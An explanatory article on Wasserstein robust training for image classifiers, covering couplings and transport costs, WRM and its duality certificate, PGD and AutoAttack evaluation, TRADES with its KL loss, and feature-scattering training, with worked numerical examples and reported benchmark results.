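# Joint distributions of clean and adversarial data in Wasserstein robust training

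## Wasserstein distance, couplings and adversarial training

Wasserstein robust training fits a machine-learning model to the worst data distribution within a set distance of its training data. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. A common use is to harden image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs chosen to raise the model's loss. In the standard method, the training loss depends only on the changed data. Since 2022, several research groups have published versions that pair each unmodified ("clean") example with its changed copy in a joint distribution. The groups claim that this allows a wider range of losses and makes models generalise better.

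### Classifiers and two ways to score them

A classifier here is a function, usually a neural network with parameters θ, that takes an input x and returns a score for each of K classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all K. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. Ordinary training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over the training data.

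Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of class probabilities, a and b, by summing a_k log(a_k / b_k) over the classes. It is zero only when the two agree, and the order matters. If a model predicts (0.9, 0.1) on a clean image and (0.6, 0.4) on a changed copy, the divergence is 0.23 with the clean prediction as a and 0.31 with it as b. Unlike cross-entropy, KL divergence requires only two predictions and no label, so it suits a loss that compares a clean example with its attacked version.

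### Attacks, and how to test against them

Most experiments in this field use small colour images, most often from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual budget, written 8/255, lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Formally, the constraint is ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε with ε = 8/255, where the norm is the largest change to any single value.

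Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search that box for a damaging x'. The attack starts at x or at a random point of the box and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and clips anything that has left the box back to its edge:

x'(t+1) = Π( x'(t) + α · sign ∇L(θ, x'(t), y) )

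Here Π is the clipping. The attack returns the final x' after some number of repetitions. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of full size ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a training method. They wrote robust training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

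min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the training step then lowers the loss at the adversarial examples that PGD found. By Danskin's theorem, this step also lowers the outer objective if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

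On CIFAR-10 their network had 87.3% natural accuracy (accuracy on clean test images), while the wider of their two architectures could reach 95.2% with ordinary training. The network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack, depended on the attack. It was 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

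PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so it can make a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust it, because restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images produced many different maxima with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own model but failed badly for many later defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD stalls and the network appears robust.

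Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss that does not change when someone rescales the network's scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

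An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. Robust accuracy dropped from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, and from 68.7% to 36.45% for one later defence.

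Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it remains a popular benchmark because of its fixed settings and varied attacks. The ten CIFAR-10 models that *Auto-ART* (2026) takes from a public leaderboard have listed robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% at 8/255. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 27–64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82–94% on clean data.

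### Couplings and the cost of transport

PGD training treats each image separately, while the Wasserstein view starts from the whole distributions P of clean data and Q of adversarial data. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution π over pairs (x, x') with marginals P and Q. With finitely many points, π is a table with a row for each clean point and a column for each adversarial point. Each entry is the mass moved from that clean point to that adversarial point. The row sums must equal P, and the column sums must equal Q.

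Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781, as *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) recounts: how to move a pile of sand into a ditch at the lowest cost. Given a cost c(x, x') for moving one unit of mass from x to x', the transport cost of a coupling is the average of c over its pairs. The Wasserstein distance is what the cheapest coupling costs. For a finite order r ≥ 1 and a ground distance d between points,

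W_r(P, Q) = ( min over couplings π of E_π[ d(x, x')^r ] )^(1/r)

The order-infinity distance W_∞ replaces the average with the largest single move, again under the coupling that makes this as small as possible.

For example, let P be the distribution on the number line with mass 1/2 at each of the points 0 and 1, and let Q have mass 1/2 at each of 0.2 and 1.3. Every coupling of P and Q has the form below, for some t between 0 and 1/2.

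| | to 0.2 | to 1.3 | row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | t | 1/2 − t | 1/2 |
| from 1 | 1/2 − t | t | 1/2 |

The moves have lengths 0.2 and 1.3 in the first row and 0.8 and 0.3 in the second, so the average distance travelled is 1.05 − 1.6t. This average is smallest at t = 1/2, which sends 0 to 0.2 and 1 to 1.3, so W_1 = 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.25. The same coupling also minimizes the longest move, because any smaller t sends some mass from 0 to 1.3, so W_∞ = 0.3.

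### Average budgets and maximum budgets

A Wasserstein ball of radius ε is the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of a central distribution. In robust training, the centre is the distribution that puts equal mass on every training example. The ball is the uncertainty set, from which the adversary may pick any distribution. The worst-case distribution is the one in the ball that gives the model the highest expected loss.

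KL divergence could also define such a set, but it suits this purpose poorly because adversarial images are nearly always absent from the training data. The divergence from the training data is infinite for any distribution with mass on an image outside the training set, so a KL ball around the training data can only reweight the images already there. Wasserstein sets permit shifts to unseen samples, as *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) notes, but they make computation harder.

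The order of the distance determines how the adversary can divide the perturbation among points. In the two-point example with a radius of 0.25, W_1 lets the adversary leave 0 alone and move 1 all the way to 1.5, since half the mass travelling 0.5 averages out at 0.25. If the classifier's decision boundary is at 1.4, that is enough to cross it. The adversary could even split off a hundredth of the total mass and send it 25 units away. W_∞ with the same radius limits each point's movement to 0.25, so the point at 1 can get no further than 1.25, whatever happens at 0.

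Between these extremes the effect is gradual. If a fraction m of the mass moves, it can travel ε / m^(1/r) at order r. For half the mass and a radius of 0.25, that distance is 0.5 at order 1, about 0.35 at order 2 and about 0.27 at order 10, and it approaches 0.25 as the order grows. In the limit, only the longest distance matters, regardless of how much mass moves, as the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains.

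The norm ‖·‖∞ is easy to confuse with W_∞ because both take a maximum. The norm measures the largest change to any pixel in one image, while W_∞ measures the largest move of any image in the dataset. A method can combine the pixel norm with a Wasserstein distance of any order.

### A clean distribution and a rule for perturbing it

Any coupling of clean and adversarial data splits into two factors:

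π(x, x') = p(x) q(x' | x)

The first factor, p, is the clean distribution. The second, q, is a rule that specifies where each clean example's mass goes. Dividing each entry in the table by its row total gives q. At t = 1/2 the rule sends 0 to 0.2 with certainty; at t = 0.4 it sends 0 to 0.2 with probability 0.8 and to 1.3 with probability 0.2. The same factorization exists for continuous data under mild conditions, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) uses it to build the theory of the Wasserstein distance. One can sample a pair from π by drawing a clean example from p and then its perturbed version from q. Since training holds p fixed at the clean data, choosing a coupling amounts to choosing q.

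If q sends each example to exactly one point, it is a transport map, x' = T(x). *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) describes the adversary this way, and PGD run from a fixed starting point also has this form. A random q is more general because it can spread the mass of one image over many perturbed copies, whereas a map, as Peyré points out, cannot send a single point mass to two different places.

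With this factorisation, PGD training is a special case of Wasserstein robust training. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, model the attacker as a perturbation rule of this kind for each label, which leaves labels unchanged and moves no example further than ε. They prove that the highest expected loss over all such rules equals the highest over a W_∞ ball of radius ε. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove the same for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values.

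Moving every example to its own worst point within ε produces a distribution inside the W_∞ ball of radius ε, so the worst distribution in the ball is at least as bad for the model as the individual attacks. It is also no worse, because every distribution in the ball has a coupling with the clean data that moves no point farther than ε, so each of its points is already an allowed attack on some clean example. For finite r, W_r never exceeds W_∞, so the W_r ball of the same radius contains the W_∞ ball, and its worst case is at least as bad.

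Pydi and Jog's proof relies on the observation that the adversarial loss depends only on the distribution of (x', y), not on which clean example each x' came from. The coupling matters only for the distance, where it determines which distributions are close enough to the clean one.

Suppose both points in the example carry the same label, and let the model's output simply be f(x) = x. Pairing 0 with 0.2 and 1 with 1.3 changes the output by 0.25 on average. Crossing the pairs, 0 with 1.3 and 1 with 0.2, changes it by 1.05. The adversarial data are identical in the two cases, so every loss computed from x' and y alone has the same value in both. A loss that penalises the change in output does not. For such a loss the adversary's problem is no longer a search over distributions Q in a ball,

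max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ(x', y) ],

and becomes a search over couplings whose first marginal is the clean data:

max over π with first marginal P and transport cost within the budget of E_π[ ℓ(x, x', y) ]

When ℓ does not depend on x, the joint problem reduces to the standard one, so in theory the joint version is more general. Experiments and generalisation theory are needed to determine whether this generality helps a trained network, and so whether the training loss should take the pair (x, x') or only x'.

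## Training only on the worst-case distribution: Wasserstein risk minimisation

The standard problem, in which the loss depends on x' alone, is hard to solve directly because the maximum runs over every distribution in a ball. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made it workable for neural networks by replacing it with a separate search around each training example. Their method, Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), is the natural baseline for the joint-distribution methods. It trains the parameters θ on

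min over θ of max over Q with W_c(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x', y) ]

Here W_c is the minimum average transport cost over all couplings, without the r-th root that appears in W_r. The budget ε is therefore in units of cost. If the cost is squared distance, a budget of ε corresponds to a W_2 radius of √ε. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the adversary can move only the inputs.

### From a ball of distributions to one search per example

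Fix the model and write ℓ(x') for its loss. The search over the ball is equivalent to the search over couplings, here with a loss that ignores x:

max over π with first marginal P and E_π[ c(x, x') ] ≤ ε of E_π[ ℓ(x') ]

Now put a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of transport cost. Any coupling within the budget leaves ε − E_π[c] unspent, which is never negative, so adding λ times that amount can only raise the objective:

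E_π[ ℓ(x') ] ≤ λε + E_π[ ℓ(x') − λc(x, x') ]

For a given x, no perturbation rule q(x' | x) can beat always picking the x' with the highest value of ℓ(x') − λc(x, x'). Hence

E_π[ ℓ(x') ] ≤ λε + E_P[ φ_λ(x) ], with φ_λ(x) = sup over x' of { ℓ(x') − λc(x, x') }

(The supremum, sup, is the maximum where one exists and otherwise the lowest upper bound.) This holds for every price, so the price that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the tightest bound:

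worst-case loss ≤ inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[ φ_λ(x) ] }

The right-hand side is the dual problem. It contains only the clean distribution and a single unknown number, λ.

The steps so far prove only an upper bound. Strong duality says that the two sides are equal, and Blanchet and Murthy (2016) proved it under mild conditions in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. The transport cost must be nonnegative, lower semicontinuous and zero only when x' = x. The loss must be upper semicontinuous and have a finite average on the clean data. Continuous functions meet both semicontinuity conditions. The loss need not be convex, which matters for neural networks. Sinha and colleagues give a shorter proof for convex costs. Leaving the data in place has zero transport cost, so any positive budget leaves some slack, and standard optimisation theory then allows the maximum over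 Q and the minimum over λ to be swapped.

Blanchet and Murthy also describe the optimal attack. It moves mass only to points that attain the supremum in φ_λ, and it uses the whole budget if the optimal λ is positive. If the optimal λ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the data to wherever the loss is highest. If the loss grows faster than the transport cost, for example as the cube of the distance when the cost grows as the square, the worst case is infinite for any positive budget. Even a finite worst case may have no distribution that attains it. Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give an example with all the data at 0, where a sequence of two-point distributions approaches the supremum but no distribution attains it.

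### A linear loss worked through

Let inputs be numbers, let the loss be ℓ(x') = ax' with a > 0, and let the cost be (x' − x)². For a given price, the adversary maximises ax' − λ(x' − x)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

x' = x + a/(2λ), so φ_λ(x) = ax + a²/(4λ)

The dual is then the minimum over λ of λε + a E_P[x] + a²/(4λ). Its derivative vanishes at λ = a/(2√ε). At that price every point moves by √ε, and the worst-case mean loss is

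a E_P[x] + a√ε

which is the clean mean loss plus a√ε. With half the data at 0 and half at 1, a = 2 and ε = 0.01, the optimal price is 10, each point moves 0.1 to the right, and the mean loss rises from 1 to 1.2.

A direct argument confirms that the bound is tight here. The average move is at most the square root of the average squared move. The budget limits the average squared move to ε, so the average move is at most √ε, and no attack can add more than a√ε to the mean loss.

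### Why WRM fixes the price

Sinha and colleagues consider the problem with a prescribed ε intractable for deep networks. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) likewise calls direct training on this problem computationally infeasible. WRM therefore fixes λ in advance instead of searching over it, and minimises the average of φ_λ(x) over the training data.

A large enough penalty λ also makes each inner search easy. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L, and the transport cost c curves upwards at a rate of at least 1 in every direction. If λ > L, the downward curvature of −λc outweighs any upward curvature of the loss. Then ℓ(x') − λc(x, x') is strongly concave in x', so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. This works only for modest robustness, because a large λ corresponds to a small budget.

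WRM fixes λ, so it does not control the budget directly. In the linear example with λ = 10, doubling the slope a from 2 to 4 doubles each move from 0.1 to 0.2 and quadruples the average transport cost from 0.01 to 0.04. With a fixed budget ε, the adversary adds a√ε to the loss, whereas with a fixed λ, φ_λ adds a²/(4λ), so WRM penalises steep losses more heavily than the fixed-budget problem does. The user learns the effective budget only afterwards, by averaging the transport cost of the moves.

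### The training loop

Each step of WRM has two parts:

1. Draw a training example (x, y). Starting at x, run gradient ascent on ℓ(θ; x', y) − λc(x, x') to find an approximate maximiser x̂.
2. Update the parameters with the gradient of the ordinary loss at that point: θ ← θ − α ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x̂, y).

The update omits the transport penalty because the penalty does not contain θ. When the loss is smooth and the inner problem has a unique maximiser, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient of the loss at that maximiser is exactly the gradient of φ_λ. Sinha and colleagues report that the procedure takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

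Their convergence theorem covers losses that are not convex in θ. It requires λ > L, a strongly convex cost, bounded noise in the gradients, and a loss whose gradients change at a limited rate in both θ and x. If F(θ) is the expected value of φ_λ, the squared length of its gradient, averaged over T steps, is at most

A/√T + Be/(λ − L)

where e is the error of the inner search and A and B are constants with respect to T. The theorem promises only that the gradient becomes small, not that training finds the best parameters. More steps do not remove the term in e, and the bound deteriorates as the price falls towards L.

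Many networks fail the smoothness condition because they use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a kink there. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard in general. They recommend smooth activations instead, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which follows an exponential curve below zero.

### What the certificate guarantees

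Strong duality also gives a guarantee for data outside the training set. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability, and for every θ, λ and ε at once,

worst-case loss around the true distribution ≤ λε + (training average of φ_λ) + error term

where the error term shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples. For a trained model the bound is tightest at the budget ε̂ that the attacks actually spent, that is, the average of c(x, x̂) over the training data. At ε̂ the first two terms add up to the average loss on the adversarial training examples, so the certificate costs almost nothing to compute.

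The certificate has two weaknesses. First, its error term depends on the complexity of the whole model class. In one version it grows as √(d/n) for d parameters and n training examples, so the bound is of little use for a network with more parameters than training examples. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the error term out when they plot the certificate. Second, if the inner search stops below the global maximum, the computed φ_λ is too low and the upper bound may not hold. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the inner problem is concave.

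Applying duality directly to a test set avoids the error term. If each test example can be moved at a transport cost of up to ε, the average worst-case loss is at most λε plus the test average of φ_λ. This bound holds for any network if the inner search is exact, but it applies only to the examples in that test set.

### The experiments of 2017

The experiments of Sinha and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. They ran their image experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits much easier than CIFAR-10, and their main attack was 15-step PGD, which they used three years before AutoAttack appeared.

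The experiment compared five ways of training a small convolutional network with ELU activations: ordinary training, WRM, the single-step gradient method, its iterated version, and PGD training. WRM used squared Euclidean distance as its transport cost, and the other robust methods used a Euclidean perturbation radius equal to the square root of WRM's effective budget. All five networks reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. WRM made the fewest errors under PGD attacks measured in either the Euclidean or the maximum norm. With the chosen penalty, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the theory applied to nearly all of them.

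Halving the transport penalty removed most of this advantage, and the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the images. When Sinha and colleagues trained the competing methods on maximum-norm attacks instead, WRM still did better against small perturbations but worse against large ones. Their evidence therefore supports WRM for perturbations too small to see, and they call it a heuristic for larger ones.

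In another experiment they applied the idea to Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, an adversary shifted the next state at a price. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and averaged the number of steps survived over 1,000 trials:

| Test environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
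|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents scored 400 in three easier environments. The robust agent's gains in the harder ones are large, but it was compared only with an agent that had no robust training, because the other methods had no obvious equivalent budget in this setting. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) still presents training against attacks on whole distributions as a need that recent attacks had exposed.

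### Pointwise training as the order-infinity case

The W_∞ ball gives the same worst case as attacking each example separately, as Pydi and Jog proved, and the dual shows what happens to the price in that case. Write the constraint W_r(P, Q) ≤ ρ as an average cost of at most 1, with cost (d(x, x')/ρ)^r. As r grows, the cost of any move shorter than ρ tends to zero and the cost of any longer move grows without limit. In the limit the adversary moves freely up to ρ and never beyond it, whatever the positive price. The term λε, now simply λ, can shrink to zero, which leaves

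E_P[ sup over x' with d(x, x') ≤ ρ of ℓ(x') ]

With the maximum norm as d, this is the training objective of Mądry and colleagues. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) sets out the finite-order and order-infinity duals side by side, and only the finite-order dual includes a penalty on distance. In practice, WRM penalises the distance an example is moved, while PGD training clips the perturbation.

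### What a finite-order ball allows in addition

In the linear example every point moves equally far, so a W_2 budget and a pointwise limit of √ε give the same result. The results differ when moving some examples increases the loss more per unit of transport cost than moving others.

Take a linear regression model with weights θ and squared loss. For a W_2 radius of √ε, Mehrabi and colleagues derive the worst-case loss

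( √(clean mean squared error) + √ε · ‖θ‖ )²

In the solution to the inner problem, the adversary moves each example in proportion to its existing prediction error. Suppose ‖θ‖ = 1, √ε = 0.5, and two equally weighted examples have errors of 1 and 3. The adversary moves them by about 0.22 and 0.67, which raises the mean squared error from 5 to about 7.49. A pointwise adversary that can move each example by at most 0.5 raises it only to 7.25.

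The contrast is sharper for classification when the loss counts errors. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that the adversary then solves a fractional knapsack problem, in which items can be divided to fit a limited budget. Moving a unit of mass across the decision boundary uses budget equal to its distance from the boundary, so the adversary starts with the correctly classified examples nearest to it. If the nearest is at distance η, a small enough budget ε raises the error rate by ε/η.

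With 100 equally weighted examples, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.004, the increase is 0.8 percentage points. The adversary moves 80% of one example's mass across the boundary and leaves the other 20% in place. Because this attack splits an example's mass, it is a random rule q rather than a map. A pointwise adversary limited to moves of 0.004 could not change any prediction. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for small budgets, training against the Wasserstein adversary selects the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified example. When the classes overlap, it selects the classifier with the largest margin among those with the fewest errors.

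The extra freedom can also make training too cautious. For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples safely on the correct side, Khim and Loh compare a Wasserstein penalty with a bound for pointwise attacks. The Wasserstein penalty is proportional to the norm of the weights. The pointwise bound multiplies that norm by the share of examples that incur a loss under attack, so its penalty nearly vanishes when a good robust classifier exists.

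Despite this freedom, the search for a worst-case distribution can often stay close to the data. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) shows that worst-case distributions have a simple structure, and that ordinary robust optimisation can approximate the problem for a finite dataset to any accuracy.

### Where the clean example enters

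With the label restored, the quantity that WRM minimises for each example is

φ_λ(x, y) = sup over x' of { ℓ(θ; x', y) − λc(x, x') }

The clean input x determines the transport penalty on each x' and is the starting point of the ascent, but it does not appear in the loss. Once the search has produced x̂, the parameter update uses only x̂ and y. The same is true of PGD training, where the clean input sets the centre of the box.

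WRM controls the clean loss indirectly. Staying at x incurs no transport penalty, so if x̂ is an exact maximiser, the clean loss cannot exceed the adversarial loss. But suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 at x̂. The adversarial cross-entropy is 0.51 whether the clean prediction is 0.65 or 0.9. The KL divergence from the clean prediction to the adversarial one is about 0.005 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, but WRM's loss cannot capture this difference. Proponents of joint distributions object to this restriction. Robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data, is a separate issue.

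The dual upper bound can be derived in the same way for a pair loss ℓ(x, x') as for ℓ(x'), because the adversary already chooses a coupling and the inner search already holds x fixed. The per-example problem becomes the supremum of ℓ(x, x') − λc(x, x'), and the parameter update then depends on the model's predictions at both points.

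## Comparing each clean example with its attacked version: TRADES and related losses

Losses that use the predictions at both x and x' are older than the joint-distribution methods. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) penalised changes in a model's prediction under small perturbations, mainly so that the model could learn from unlabelled data. For each example, the method (VAT) finds the perturbation r within a Euclidean radius that most changes the prediction. It then adds the divergence between the predictions at x and x + r to the ordinary loss. This term needs no label because its target is the model's current prediction at x, which is held fixed during the update. VAT takes at most three times as long as ordinary training.

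### How TRADES splits the robust error

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) uses a similar penalty as a defence against attacks. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive it for two classes, with labels y = ±1 and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. An example counts towards the robust error if any x' within ε of x gets the wrong sign. Either the model is already wrong at x, or it is right at x but the decision boundary lies within ε. The first case is the natural error and the second is the boundary error, so

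robust error = natural error + boundary error

Reducing one part of the robust error can increase the other. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always predicts +1 has natural and robust errors of 50%.

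Both errors count mistakes, which makes them intractable to minimise directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a surrogate loss φ(f(x)y), such as the hinge or logistic loss. The surrogate must be classification-calibrated: giving an example the sign of its less likely label must always cost more, on average, than the best available score. Let R_φ be the mean surrogate loss, and let a star mark the lowest value that any classifier can reach. Then, for any λ > 0,

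robust error − natural error* ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ − R_φ* ) + E[ max over x' within ε of φ( f(x) f(x') / λ ) ]

The function ψ depends only on φ, and for the hinge loss ψ(t) = t. Here λ is a scaling constant, not the penalty coefficient on transport.

The last term bounds the boundary error from above. If the decision boundary lies within ε of x, some x' within that distance has a score that is zero or of the opposite sign, so f(x)f(x') ≤ 0. The usual surrogate losses φ are decreasing and have φ(0) ≥ 1, so the maximum over x' is at least 1 for every example included in the boundary error. This term compares the predictions at x and x' and does not use the label.

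Zhang and colleagues also prove that no bound of this form can be tighter for all distributions and classifiers at once, although it may be loose in a particular case. They tested the bound on the MNIST digits 1 and 3, where its two sides differed by only 0.006 to 0.007. But the robust error was about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

### The loss, the attack and the weight β

To handle more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy and drop ψ⁻¹, leaving λ to set the balance between the two terms. The usual form today, as in Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, has KL divergence in the second term:

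CE(f(x), y) + β · max over x' within ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x') ), with β = 1/λ

The cross-entropy between two predictions is their KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. That entropy does not depend on x', so both forms give the same attack, although their gradients with respect to θ differ.

The attack is PGD with the divergence in place of the usual loss. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at x, so the search has to start from x plus a little random noise. The parameter update then lowers the whole loss, so the update depends directly on both x and x', as *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) notes. TRADES pairs each clean image with one attacked copy of itself.

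A larger β gives more weight to stable predictions and less to correct ones. In the striped example, the solution approaches the stripe-following classifier as β tends to zero and the constant classifier as β grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a small network and 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
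| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the value from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers natural accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowers natural accuracy by 2.

With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% natural accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues in the same test. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.4%. TRADES also won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. Attackers in that challenge could see only the models' predicted labels. TRADES remains a common baseline, and *SORA* (2026) runs it with β = 6.

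### Two perturbations ranked in opposite order

Replacing cross-entropy with KL divergence can change which perturbation the attack prefers. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the attacker can choose between perturbations A and B:

| Input | Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy with the label | KL from the clean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean x | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.69 | 0 |
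| A | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| B | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.69 | 0.42 |

PGD training would pick A, which makes the model choose the wrong class. TRADES would pick B because it moves more probability between the two wrong classes, even though the prediction is still correct and the cross-entropy has not changed. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes TRADES as generating the data whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction, rather than the most adversarial data.

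Both attacks maximise a KL divergence. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) points out that minimising cross-entropy at x' is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the label to the prediction, because the label's entropy is constant. PGD training therefore uses the divergence from the label, while TRADES uses the divergence from the clean prediction. The two would be the same if the clean prediction matched a label of (1, 0, 0) exactly, so the choice matters most when the model is unsure about the clean example.

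In this example, the KL term does little to correct A. TRADES uses the clean cross-entropy to raise the probability of the correct class at x, and the KL term to keep nearby predictions close to the prediction at x.

### TRADES under stronger attacks

In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) retrained TRADES with its official code and tested it against attacks including PGD, a margin-based attack and an attack on the network's features. At β = 6, robust accuracy fell only from 56.1% under 20 steps of PGD to 52.6% when the model had to classify an image correctly under every attack.

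Li and colleagues found a problem with TRADES that depends on the random seed. They trained it on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the seed. One run had 24.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and another had 28.7%. AutoAttack reduced the first to 20.3% and the second to 10.4%, so the model that did better under PGD was about half as robust under the stronger attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was far more effective than PGD against the second model. This is a symptom of gradient masking, in which the loss surface is so rugged that following gradients no longer leads to damaging perturbations.

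With a batch size of 256, Li and colleagues saw this in all ten runs at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. With smaller batches, it occurred in one of ten runs even at β = 6. When the problem began, the gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Accuracy on the attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on the clean ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to the attack used in training. The KL term is small if predictions are stable, but also if PGD fails to find a perturbation that would change them. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a model is robust, which is a reason to test models trained with any pair loss using gradient-free attacks.

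### Transport between a clean and an attacked batch

A batch-level comparison treats the clean images as one distribution and their attacked versions as another. The transport distance between them depends on where the model's outputs for each group lie, but not on which attacked image came from which clean one. If an attack makes the outputs for a batch of two images swap places, both outputs have changed but the transport distance is zero.

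Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, use this distance to choose the attack. The dissimilarity between clean image i and attacked image j is one minus the cosine similarity of their features, taken from the network just before the softmax. The distance D between the batches is the smallest average dissimilarity over all couplings.

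The attack changes all the images in the batch together to increase D, while keeping each image inside its own pixel box. Zhang and Wang chose an attack that doesn't use labels to avoid label leaking, in which a perturbation depends so closely on the label that the network can predict the label from the perturbation.

Feature scattering uses transport only to generate the attack, where it couples batches. The parameter update then lowers the ordinary cross-entropy at the attacked images, as in PGD training, and the only data it uses are x' and y. Because the attack and the model optimise different quantities, training is no longer a min-max problem over a single loss.

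Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy for their method on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 44.9% for PGD training. Their ablation suggests that the way clean and attacked images are matched affects accuracy, which was 57.5% when each clean image was matched only with its own attacked copy and 57.1% when it was matched equally with every attacked image in the batch.

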